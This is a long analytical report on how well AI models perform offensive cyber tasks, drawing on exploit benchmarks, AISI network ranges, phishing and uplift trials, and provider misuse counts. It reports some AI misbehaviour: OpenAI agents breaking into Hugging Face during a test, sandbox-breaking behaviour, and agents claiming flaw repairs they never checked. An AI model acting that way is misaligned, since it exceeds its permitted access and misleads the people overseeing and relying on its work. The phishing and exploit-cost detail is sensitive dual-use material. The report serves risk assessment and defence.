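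The best models score too high on both kinds of test for the results to show which model is better. According to jc-aiwiki, which summarises an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scores close to the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym. Epoch AI thinks such high scores are one reason people disagreed in the spring about whether Mythos Preview was overhyped. It was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks, but many of the tests people first used to compare them left little room for higher scores. Some critics had also tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

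Epoch AI then combined about 15 cyber tests, including newer and harder ones, into a single index. According to the summary, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The index is weaker evidence about how well models find flaws, because most of the tests measure how well a model builds an attack once it knows the flaw, and almost none cleanly measures how well it finds one.

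### Finding a flaw without a description

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, removed the description of the flaw. Agents get only a project's code and the tools to build it, and they must find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it, and write a repair. The test has 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects, and half of the codebases have more than 613,000 lines. The typical official repair changes only seven lines in one file.

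An agent succeeds if its input crashes the original program, its repair stops that crash, and the project's own tests still pass. The researchers also run the repaired program on the input that triggers the flaw they had in mind, to see whether the agent repaired that flaw or a different one. In an easier version of the task, the agent starts with the crash and only has to write the repair. Each attempt can cost up to $10 and last up to 90 minutes.

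| Agent's model | Repaired a flaw after being given the crash | Found, triggered and repaired any flaw | Repaired the intended flaw too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The three models were almost equally good at repairing a flaw, so they differ mostly in how well they find one. In about two thirds of GPT-5.4's successes, the repair left the intended flaw in place, which usually means the agent had found a different one. These successes are still a concern because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

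The flaws are historical, so a model might remember them from its training. Shi and colleagues compared each model's results on flaws that became public before and after its training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well on both (34.2% and 34.8%), which is good evidence that it wasn't relying on memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%. This drop could be due to chance, as Shi and colleagues point out, or to memory, and there were too few recent flaws to tell which.

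All of these flaws are memory errors in C and C++ programs, which are convenient to test because a crash proves that the error exists. A password in a web page's code doesn't cause a crash, so the scores are weak evidence of whether models can find flaws like the shopkeeper's. A crash also isn't yet an attack, since many inputs that crash a program only stop it.

### Turning a flaw into an attack

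ExploitGym tests the next step after CyberGym. The agent receives an input that triggers a known flaw, a description of the flaw and the program's source code, and has to find a way to run its own commands where it shouldn't be able to. Of the 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites) and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

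Wang and colleagues put a secret text where only a successful attacker could read it, so an agent that submits the right text has broken in. A model judge then reads the record of the attempt, which counts as a success only if the judge finds that the agent used the flaw it was given. In the main experiment, each agent had two hours per task, and the standard defences that real computers use against such attacks were off. The researchers then turned the defences on and had each agent repeat the tasks it had succeeded on.

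| Model | Successes with defences off | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17.5%) | 45 (5.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13.4%) | 21 (2.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6.0%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Four other models together | 38 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the attacks, but they worked less well against better models. Only 3 of GPT-5.4's 54 attacks still worked, compared with 45 of Mythos Preview's 157. If that pattern continues, current defences will be less effective against later models.

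The percentages are shares of all 898 tasks, and nobody knows how many of the flaws can be turned into an attack. Together, the models in the study exploited 239, counting some six-hour runs, so at least that many can be. Agents also broke in more often than the table shows. Mythos Preview captured the secret text 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it used a different flaw from the one it had been given, sometimes after deciding that the given one was useless. Counting only the intended flaw makes the models easier to compare, but a gang could use any flaw that worked.

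Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is a little less certain than it looks. Anthropic helped run Mythos Preview's tests, the model received adjusted instructions, and only a Claude model judged its attempts. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 attempts, the Claude judge made two mistakes, both in the agent's favour. At that rate, Mythos Preview's total would be about five too high, which isn't enough to change the ranking.

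Scores have risen quickly since those tests, which appeared in May. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives GPT-6 Astra, released in September, a score of 42.4%. That would be about 381 tasks, far more than all the models in the original study completed together. OpenAI's time limit and settings may have differed, so the exact increase is uncertain. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, so that test is now also too easy for the best model. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench as grading how far an agent gets towards a full attack instead of treating a crash as success.

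### Crossing a company's network

A gang that has broken into one computer at an accounting firm still needs other working attacks to reach the tax records. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out this kind of multi-step attack using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts have built with a chain of weaknesses. The agent starts with access to the network and has to reach the end of the chain by itself.

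Mythos Preview solved a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network, in six of ten attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. In an earlier test, The Decoder reported, it got stuck partway through Cooling Tower's office network. The newer result came from a later version of the model, so results for "Mythos Preview" need a date to show which version was tested.

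In July, AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 5. *It was in the system card*, a blog post by onyxdigital, quotes the results from Anthropic's document. Opus 5 solved The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt. With so few attempts, the difference between six and eight successes could easily be chance, and AISI described the two models' performance as comparable. AISI concluded that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them.

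AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It finds that this length has been growing at close to the rate that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found for software work, where it doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, the length grows roughly sevenfold in a year, so a cyber range that is a hard test for models may become an easy one within a few months.

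### From scores to risk levels

OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the top level, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

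OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, one level below Critical. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it announced that the model's preliminary test results were too strong to rule out a Critical rating. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, which no earlier OpenAI model had done.

The rating led to stronger protections. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its stored copies and monitoring of the tools it uses. Android Central reported that at launch Astra could help with defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but that OpenAI blocked it from creating attacks. Trusted users were to get more access later.

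The two conditions for Critical refer to "many" systems and "hardened" targets, and neither specifies a test score. But the main ExploitGym results come from programs with their defences off, and the AISI ranges have no defenders. OpenAI therefore has to judge whether a model that scores 42.4% on one test and 100% on another can break into many well-protected systems. Preparing for Critical as soon as it couldn't be ruled out was sensible, because the harm from underrating a model is much greater than the inconvenience of overrating it.

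Anthropic mostly compares each new model with its earlier ones. It reports in the Opus 5 system card that the model wasn't specially trained for security work. Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws but far worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic gave it the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that they are looser for work on flaws in source code. This exception fits the results fairly well, since defenders have to find a flaw to repair it but don't have to attack anyone with it.

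In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and far outperformed Opus 5 on nearly all of those it published. The company again put filters on the public version, Fable. It did the same with version 5.2 in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. A filter can block fewer requests because it has become more precise or more lax, so the drop is an improvement only if the filter still catches as many dangerous requests.

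Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds are based on "vibes". He says the numbers go up, and then the company decides whether they have gone up enough. He was writing mainly about biology and autonomous research, and he thinks most of the decisions turn out well, but the complaint applies to cyberattacks too. If a company named in advance the score that would trigger a stronger safeguard, outsiders could check whether it kept its word. However, a fixed score goes out of date quickly when models max out a new test within months.

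### Real systems

If the tests measure real abilities, those abilities should also appear outside the tests. In the clearest case, which nobody planned, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. By September, Anthropic had raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Onyxdigital argues that the published measurements were correct, but that nobody had used them to decide how to contain the models during testing. That seems a fair criticism, at least with hindsight, because a model that can cross a simulated network needs more than simple containment.

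In October, PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, received emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). This is consistent with the CyberGym-E2E results, but people directed the audits, so it's unclear how much the models contributed to finding the flaws.

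News of the PHP flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, amid fears that attackers using AI would move faster than the repairs. Five days after the repairs came out, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks by then. Neither the speed of the break-ins nor the lack of reported mass attacks should be attributed to AI without knowing how the attackers worked.

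The same month, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports Cathedral's claim that the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

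Both companies have a reason to favor their own account, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. But they agree that the agents got in, which matters more for judging the tests than how far they got. The AISI ranges start after the attacker has gained access, a step the agents managed here against a company that takes security seriously. One success doesn't give a success rate, though, because a startup that had tried twenty companies and entered one would probably have announced only that one.

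CyberGym, its successor and ExploitGym all use mistakes in particular programs, so a high score on them wouldn't have shown that a model could find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have told the US government about such weaknesses. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, they said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

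The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, but the joint statement announced no pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. A repair to PHP fixes one product, but a weak cryptographic method may be used in thousands of products and can take years to replace. Early warning of such a weakness is therefore unusually valuable to defenders, though a leak would also do unusual harm.

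### Whether the scores are too high or too low

AISI says its ranges have no human defenders, no defensive software and no "alert penalties", meaning that an agent loses nothing by doing something that would set off an alarm on a real network. The Decoder notes that these results don't show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

The missing penalties matter a lot because they make every failure free. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts, as Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower. If it can try five times and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

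1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

But if the defenders notice the first failure and shut the agent out, its chance of success stays at 30%. It may be lower, since some of the attempts that succeeded in the simulation would also have set off alarms.

The usual reply is that scores also leave out what a well-funded attacker could add, and good evidence supports this. In CyberGym-E2E, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 0.4% of tasks with a budget of $1, 19.2% with $10, and 34.1% with no cost limit. When Shi and colleagues let it retry the tasks it had failed, with an explanation of what had gone wrong, the total rose to 41.2%. An attacker wouldn't have all of that explanation, but would at least know whether the attack had worked. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview was still succeeding at more tasks well after the two-hour limit, and none of the agents had specialized tools for this work.

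Nor would the funding have to be large. GPT-5.5's attempts at ExploitGym cost an estimated $34.55 each. Including all the failures, each of its 120 successes therefore cost

898 × $34.55 / 120 = about $259.

The programs attacked had their defences turned off, so the figure isn't the cost of breaking into a modern browser. But a gang could afford hundreds of attempts at that price.

Both sides are right, but their points don't cancel out. More money and more attempts raise a model's score on a network nobody is monitoring, but they may not help at all where each attempt makes discovery more likely. There is therefore strong evidence that current models can attack a small, poorly defended company, probably somewhat better than the scores suggest. An accounting firm where nobody reads the security alerts, for example, isn't very different from the simulation. It is much less clear whether the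 models could do the same to a large bank. AISI plans to test models on networks with active monitoring and a live response to intrusions, and those results will be more informative than another high score on The Last Ones.

### Whether defenders gain more

Wang and colleagues describe the ability to build attacks as useful to both defenders and attackers. Defenders can use it to find out which flaws are serious enough to repair first, and attackers can use it to attack more targets at lower cost. Some people argue that defenders gain more from it overall.

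There is a good case that defenders have the advantage. A company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and it can stop once it has found and repaired a flaw, while an attacker who finds one must still build a working attack. The test results are consistent with this. In CyberGym-E2E, agents that started with a crash repaired more than 80% of the flaws, while in ExploitGym even GPT-6 Astra turned fewer than half of the flaws into attacks. Defenders should do especially well with models like Opus 5, which are better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

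But the claim holds only if defenders can find nearly all the flaws that attackers could find. The code review study by Yang and colleagues allows a rough check. The best of their eight models found 207 of the 265 flaws, and all eight together found 242. A company that used only the best model would have missed 58 flaws, and an attacker with the other seven models could find 35 of those. The models also differed on ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview succeeded on 56 tasks that no other model solved in the main runs, and GPT-5.5 on 26. Defenders should probably use several models, even though this costs more and produces more reports to read.

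The repairs would also have to be reliable. Shi and colleagues found that a small share of the successful repairs only blocked the crash where it appeared, without fixing the underlying mistake. They recommend that people review such repairs before using them, which takes time that attackers don't have to spend. Agents also sometimes claimed to have repaired a flaw without checking that they had.

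Even a perfect repair helps only people who install it. A browser that updates itself can be safe within days, but a small shop's website may run the same old software for years, and attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw. The models could easily make the browser safer and the shop's website less safe, and an average over the two would hide the added risk to the shop.

Companies currently give their strongest models to verified defenders first, so defenders have a head start until attackers can get something similar. In 2025, AISI estimated that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in its cyber tests. The gap was smaller in its later tests, but AISI warns that these don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A few months is long enough to repair a browser, but much too short to replace a weak cryptographic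 method everywhere or to reach every shop that has never updated its website.

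## Experiments with human participants

In most tests of phishing ability, a researcher or another model judges the email, so a model can score well without fooling anybody. GPT-5.5's score on ExploitGym also doesn't measure how much the model would help a beginner who already has a search engine. Experiments with human participants can measure both effects by sending similar groups different emails or giving them different tools. Most are small because they are slow and expensive.

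### Phishing emails

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, into four groups and sent them phishing emails. The first group got an ordinary spam message with slight changes, and the second got an email written by human experts. For the third group, an AI system searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email to match, without human help. For the fourth, a person could step in to improve the system's work.

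The click rate, the share of people who opened the link, was 12% for the spam, 54% for the experts, 54% for the AI system and 56% for the AI system with human help.

These results don't establish that AI had caught up with the experts, because each group had only about 25 people. The 95% confidence interval for the system's 54% runs from about 34% to 74%, and the true difference between the system and the experts could be as much as 28 points in either direction. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the system wrote to each person individually. The system's advantage over ordinary spam is much more certain, because chance is very unlikely to produce a gap as wide as the one between 12% and 54%.

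Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a fairer comparison on 7,741 employees of a German university. A senior researcher wrote individual emails to 100 of them, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Language models did the same for 3,310 others. Everyone else got one of two generic emails.

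| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, written by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the first row, but that is the share of emails sent. The other rows use emails delivered.)

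The researcher did more than twice as well as the models, a gap too large to be chance. The team ran small models on its own hardware, and better ones would probably have narrowed the gap. But the researcher spent 29 minutes per click, and at that pace would have needed about 386 hours to write to all 3,310 people. The models' emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. An attacker who would settle for anyone's password therefore has good reason to use a model, although writing the email by hand is still the better choice for targeting one particular person.

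Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but their own control groups suggest a smaller effect. Most people who got a generic email were staff about whom the team had found nothing online, and they may click less for other reasons. The team also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have information online. Averaged over three subgroups, about 6.8% of these people clicked on the model's generic email and 4.9% on the human-written one. By that comparison, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of between 1.5 and 2, which is still a large increase at a cost of three cents.

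Models and people seem about equally good at writing generic phishing emails. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two on roughly 9,000 employees of another university. In their summary of the result, Czybik and colleagues say that the models' emails can match those written by people.

More personal information doesn't always help the attacker. In the German experiment, only 6.3% of the people with the most information online clicked on a personalised email, compared with over 12% of the others. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and used fewer specific details, which may have made the emails less convincing.

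In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge emails that GPT-4o had written about the workers' own jobs. The emails used four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. Each extra level made an email 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised by 28% the odds that a participant would say they'd click. But participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or didn't suit an email. They knew every email was fake, so the study is better evidence about what makes an email believable than about how many people would click.

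Spam filters could in principle stop all these emails before anyone read them. Czybik and colleagues had the university's filter let their emails through, but when they tested it separately, it caught only 1 of 3,949. A language model may be a better filter. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 2024 study, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones. The test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter unusable in an office.

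### Older people

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with the news agency Reuters to send emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on a link.

Carrier Management (2025), which reprinted the Reuters report, compares the 11% with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients fooled their employees with 5.8% of simulated phishing emails. But the 11% is a share of people, and most of the volunteers got more than one email. Only 12 of the 268 emails (4.5%) worked, slightly below Proofpoint's figure. The reporters had also picked the nine most persuasive messages from several dozen. The experiment shows that chatbots can write emails that fool some older people, but not that these emails work better than ordinary phishing, because no group got emails written by people.

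The test also can't rank the chatbots, and Reuters says it wasn't meant to. None of the 33 emails from ChatGPT got a click, but that would happen about 22% of the time even if its emails were exactly as good as the average.

### Chats and phone calls

In romance-baiting scams, a scammer befriends or courts someone for weeks before suggesting a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 people chat for a week with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was a language model. The participants trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, while 18% complied with the human's.

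This result is worrying because the main expense of such a scam is paying people to spend a long time on it, and a model doesn't have to be paid. But the sample is tiny, and a few different decisions would have changed the percentages a lot. The evidence that a model can perform comparably to people for a week is therefore stronger than the evidence that it outperforms them.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI system could get confidential information from people over the phone. The system called 240 participants, who played employees of an invented company. Among those who had heard nothing about the risk, 77% revealed the information, compared with 33% of those given the strongest warning. Real employees might be more careful, since the participants' secrets were made up and revealing them had no consequences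 for them.

### What participants know beforehand

The drop from 77% to 33% also shows how much a study's result can depend on what the researchers tell people. Ethical rules normally require consent, but someone who has agreed to receive phishing emails will look out for them.

Heiding and colleagues therefore told their volunteers to expect "targeted marketing emails" and revealed the real purpose only in a debriefing. This avoided making people suspicious, but people who have signed up to receive emails have a reason to open them, so all four click rates could be higher than they would be among people who hadn't signed up. The differences between the groups are more trustworthy, because everyone had been told the same thing.

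Czybik and colleagues didn't ask for individual consent, because their experiment was part of the university's compulsory security training. The university required an announcement, so a week before the first phishing email all staff received a message telling them to delete anything suspicious. The click rates are therefore probably lower than an attacker would get from people who hadn't been warned. Heiding and Lermen think their older volunteers were also unusually careful, because they knew the study was about emails and received several within a few days.

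Debriefing participants immediately can also reduce the number of clicks. In both of these experiments, clicking took people straight to a page that explained the study, so anyone who clicked once was on their guard afterwards and could warn a friend or colleague. None of the older volunteers clicked twice.

Click rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. The 54% from 2024 came from volunteers who expected emails, and the 10.4% from 2026 came from employees who expected phishing, so the lower rate doesn't mean that AI phishing became less effective.

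### Hacking with and without a model

CyberSecEval 3, by Wan and colleagues, included an early uplift trial. Novice and expert volunteers at Meta attempted "capture the flag" hacking challenges with and without a Llama 3 405B chatbot. They could use search engines in both cases. The model didn't significantly raise the share of challenges they completed, though novices seemed to benefit slightly.

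The trial found no significant uplift, but this does not rule out a small one. Wan and colleagues warn that participants' success varied so much that the trial could have detected only a large effect.

A small trial can easily miss a real uplift. Suppose that 30% of people can finish a hacking task with a search engine, and 50% can if they also have a model. A trial gives 20 people the search engine alone and another 20 both. On average, 6 people in the first group will finish and 10 in the second. But chance alone often produces a gap of four people, so by the usual standard the result is significant only if the gap reaches about six or seven. That will happen in roughly one trial in four, even though the model lets two thirds more people finish.

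A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which in this example would take about 93 people per group, or 186 in all. Heiding and colleagues calculated that they needed 100 to 125 people to detect a large effect. That was enough to detect a difference between the results of AI emails and spam, but not to determine whether AI or the experts did better.

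Small trials can also mislead when they find a significant effect. In the example, the true gap is 20 points, but the measured gap usually has to reach about 30 to count as significant, so nearly every significant result would exaggerate the effect.

One remedy is to have each person work both with and without the model, so that differences in skill between people matter less. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of freelance programmers repairing security flaws, used this design, and its planned sample of only 60 participants was meant to be enough to detect a medium-sized effect.

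### Newer uplift trials

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a larger trial, described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with limited hacking skills attempted challenges such as finding and exploiting flaws, and a randomly chosen half had AI tools. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift from AI was statistically insignificant. Participants generally struggled, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges even with AI.

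With 157 people, the imaginary trial above would have detected its 20-point effect about 73% of the time. RAND's result is therefore decent evidence against a very large uplift for beginners at that time, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The hardest challenges add little evidence, because a task that almost nobody can finish can't show a difference between the groups.

In *Beyond Automation* (November 2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues found a large effect from AI assistance. They matched 40 people into pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing, and randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each person then had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. Experts gave each proven security problem 1 to 8 points for severity.

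| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Average number of problems found | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Found a problem inside the internal network | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people |
| Tested systems that were off limits | 15 of 20 people | 2 of 20 people |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the model made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 times in 10,000. So the model almost certainly helped, but it's less clear how much. The share of people who reached the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with the model, but the rough 95% confidence interval runs from 24 to 76, and small trials tend to exaggerate effects.

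People still mattered to the results. The highest score, 158, went to someone without the model. When Yu and colleagues let the same model attack the network alone, it scored 76, above the average for people who had its help, but it never got into the internal network, where the tax records would be in the accounting firm example. That was a single run, so the failure may have been bad luck. Still, the 20 people with the model stepped in 1,131 times in total, most often to tell it what to do next, and 13 of them got in.

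The model also made participants less careful to stay within the systems they were allowed to test. Participants with the model tested forbidden systems 505 times, compared with 8 times for those without it, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. This matters mainly for honest testers, who may be breaking the law if they stray onto another company's server, since criminals have no permitted limits to respect.

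Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly because it rarely refuses security work. It was one of the three open models that refused almost nothing in the CyberDualEval tests, so an attacker could get the same help without a jailbreak or an approved account.

Yu and colleagues may have found so much more uplift than RAND because their model was newer and worked as an agent that could run commands itself. Many of their participants also already knew something about penetration testing, which may have helped them judge the model's suggestions and steer it.

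A hacking contest called NeuroGrid gives some support to this last explanation. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the 120 teams that used AI agents completed significantly more challenges than the 958 that didn't. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a lot, while less skilled ones did worse. Help Net Security says this may be the largest controlled dataset of its kind, but the teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may already have been more skilled or more enthusiastic. The contest is therefore weaker evidence than a much smaller randomised trial.

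Skill may already matter less. In June, Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents from April 2026 with people and concluded that the agents made offensive hacking accessible to far more people than 2025's models did, including people with no special expertise. The comparison measures what agents can do, and a novice could still use a good agent badly. But if the agent does nearly all the work, the novice has fewer chances to hinder it.

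### Programmers with an assistant

Experiments with programmers test whether an honest person writes less secure code with a model's help. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Some had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their requests wrote more secure code.

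The false confidence could do more damage than the flaws, because a programmer who is sure that a login page is safe will not ask for a review or add a sentence about security to the request to the model.

According to Patir and colleagues, early evidence shows that assistants can lead programmers to write less secure programs, but the two experiments that Schreiber and Tippe mention had conflicting results. This is unsurprising because each study had a few dozen participants and the tasks differed. The choice of participants also matters. *Helpful or Harmful?* recruited general programmers instead of security experts, a sensible choice because most people who use an assistant at work have little security training.

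Results from 2022 are weak evidence about programming today. Codex mostly completed short pieces of code, which a programmer would see while pasting them in. Current agents can write a whole feature that nobody reads. Their code is much better, but people check less of it, and only a new experiment could show which change matters more.

### Short tasks, volunteers and old models

A criminal gang can spend weeks on one company rather than eight hours, buy ready-made tools and ask other criminals for advice. This could make a model's help more valuable or less necessary. Volunteers, like the agents on AISI's simulated networks, also lose nothing by setting off an alarm.

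The phishing experiments usually end when a participant clicks the link. A person who clicks may still become suspicious when the page asks for a password, so click rates overstate how many accounts an attacker would get.

By the time experiments are published, the models they tested are old. The journal version of Heiding and colleagues' study came out in February 2026 with results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Francia and colleagues' study of GPT-4o came out in September 2026, more than two years after that model's release. How easily people are fooled also changes. Generic phishing emails fooled 5% to 7% of staff at the German university in 2024, but only about 4% in the later experiment, perhaps because the training had worked.

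The delay matters most for negative results. If a model helped attackers in 2024, a better one probably does too, but a model's failure to help beginners in 2025 is weak evidence that its successors will also fail. RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and by June RAND researchers reported that agents released since then had changed the situation.

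## Counts of misuse from AI providers and incident records

Most evidence about how criminals use AI comes from AI companies that catch them, security firms that investigate break-ins, and people who collect the published reports. The attackers and victims are real, which is a big advantage over experiments, but the evidence covers only the attackers somebody noticed.

### How a company finds misuse

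When people use Claude or ChatGPT online, the company that runs the model receives everything they type. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, investigators look into the accounts, and the company bans those that have broken its rules. The June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues drew on accounts that Anthropic had found this way.

An account's history usually reveals more than a single request does. A penetration tester and a criminal might both ask for a keylogger, but only the criminal is likely to ask next which of the recorded passwords open bank accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each exchange separately.

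Anthropic can't see what a criminal does with ChatGPT or with an open model run at home, and it can't ban people whose requests never looked suspicious. Attackers may also use different companies' models at different points in their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, so each company may see only a harmless-looking part. A company that sees someone write malware often can't tell whether that person ever used it.

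### The 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues had enough detail to study 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques in the summary, and matched these to entries in MITRE ATT&CK. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

That is about 17 observations per account. The median account used 16 distinct techniques, so each observation probably represents one account using one technique, however many times it did so. If so, a user who wrote fifty keyloggers would count the same as a user who wrote one.

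| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network (lateral movement) | 6.5% |

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, loosely describes the 67.3% as accounts that prepared for attacks, "such as writing malware". In the full study, these are the 560 accounts that matched ATT&CK's entry for malware development. ATT&CK's wider category for developing capabilities has 574 accounts.

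About two thirds of the accounts were therefore used to seek malicious code. Much of the help with disguising files, collecting data and weakening security tools was probably code too. ATT&CK classifies what an attacker does, not what a model contributes, so one keylogger that hides from antivirus software, switches it off and copies the victim's files could count towards each of the first four rows.

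The other 258 accounts, or 31%, are better evidence that attackers want other kinds of help. Anthropic banned these accounts for malicious cyber activity, though Guru and colleagues recorded no use of Claude to develop capabilities in them. Some of these users may have wanted short scripts that fall under other ATT&CK headings, so the share that wanted no code at all is probably below 31%.

Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement. Attackers may seldom have wanted this help, Claude may not have been very good at it, or few attackers may ever have gotten into a network.

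### What the risk scores measure

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the intended harm, and how much damage the user did or could have done.

Analysts more often multiply such factors, because an attack that lacks one ingredient fails. But multiplying would give zero to a user who had built working malware and had no known victim. Suppose that each part runs from 0 to 100, that all three count equally, and that this user gets 80, 90 and 0. (These numbers are invented.) Adding gives

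(80 + 90 + 0) / 3 = 57,

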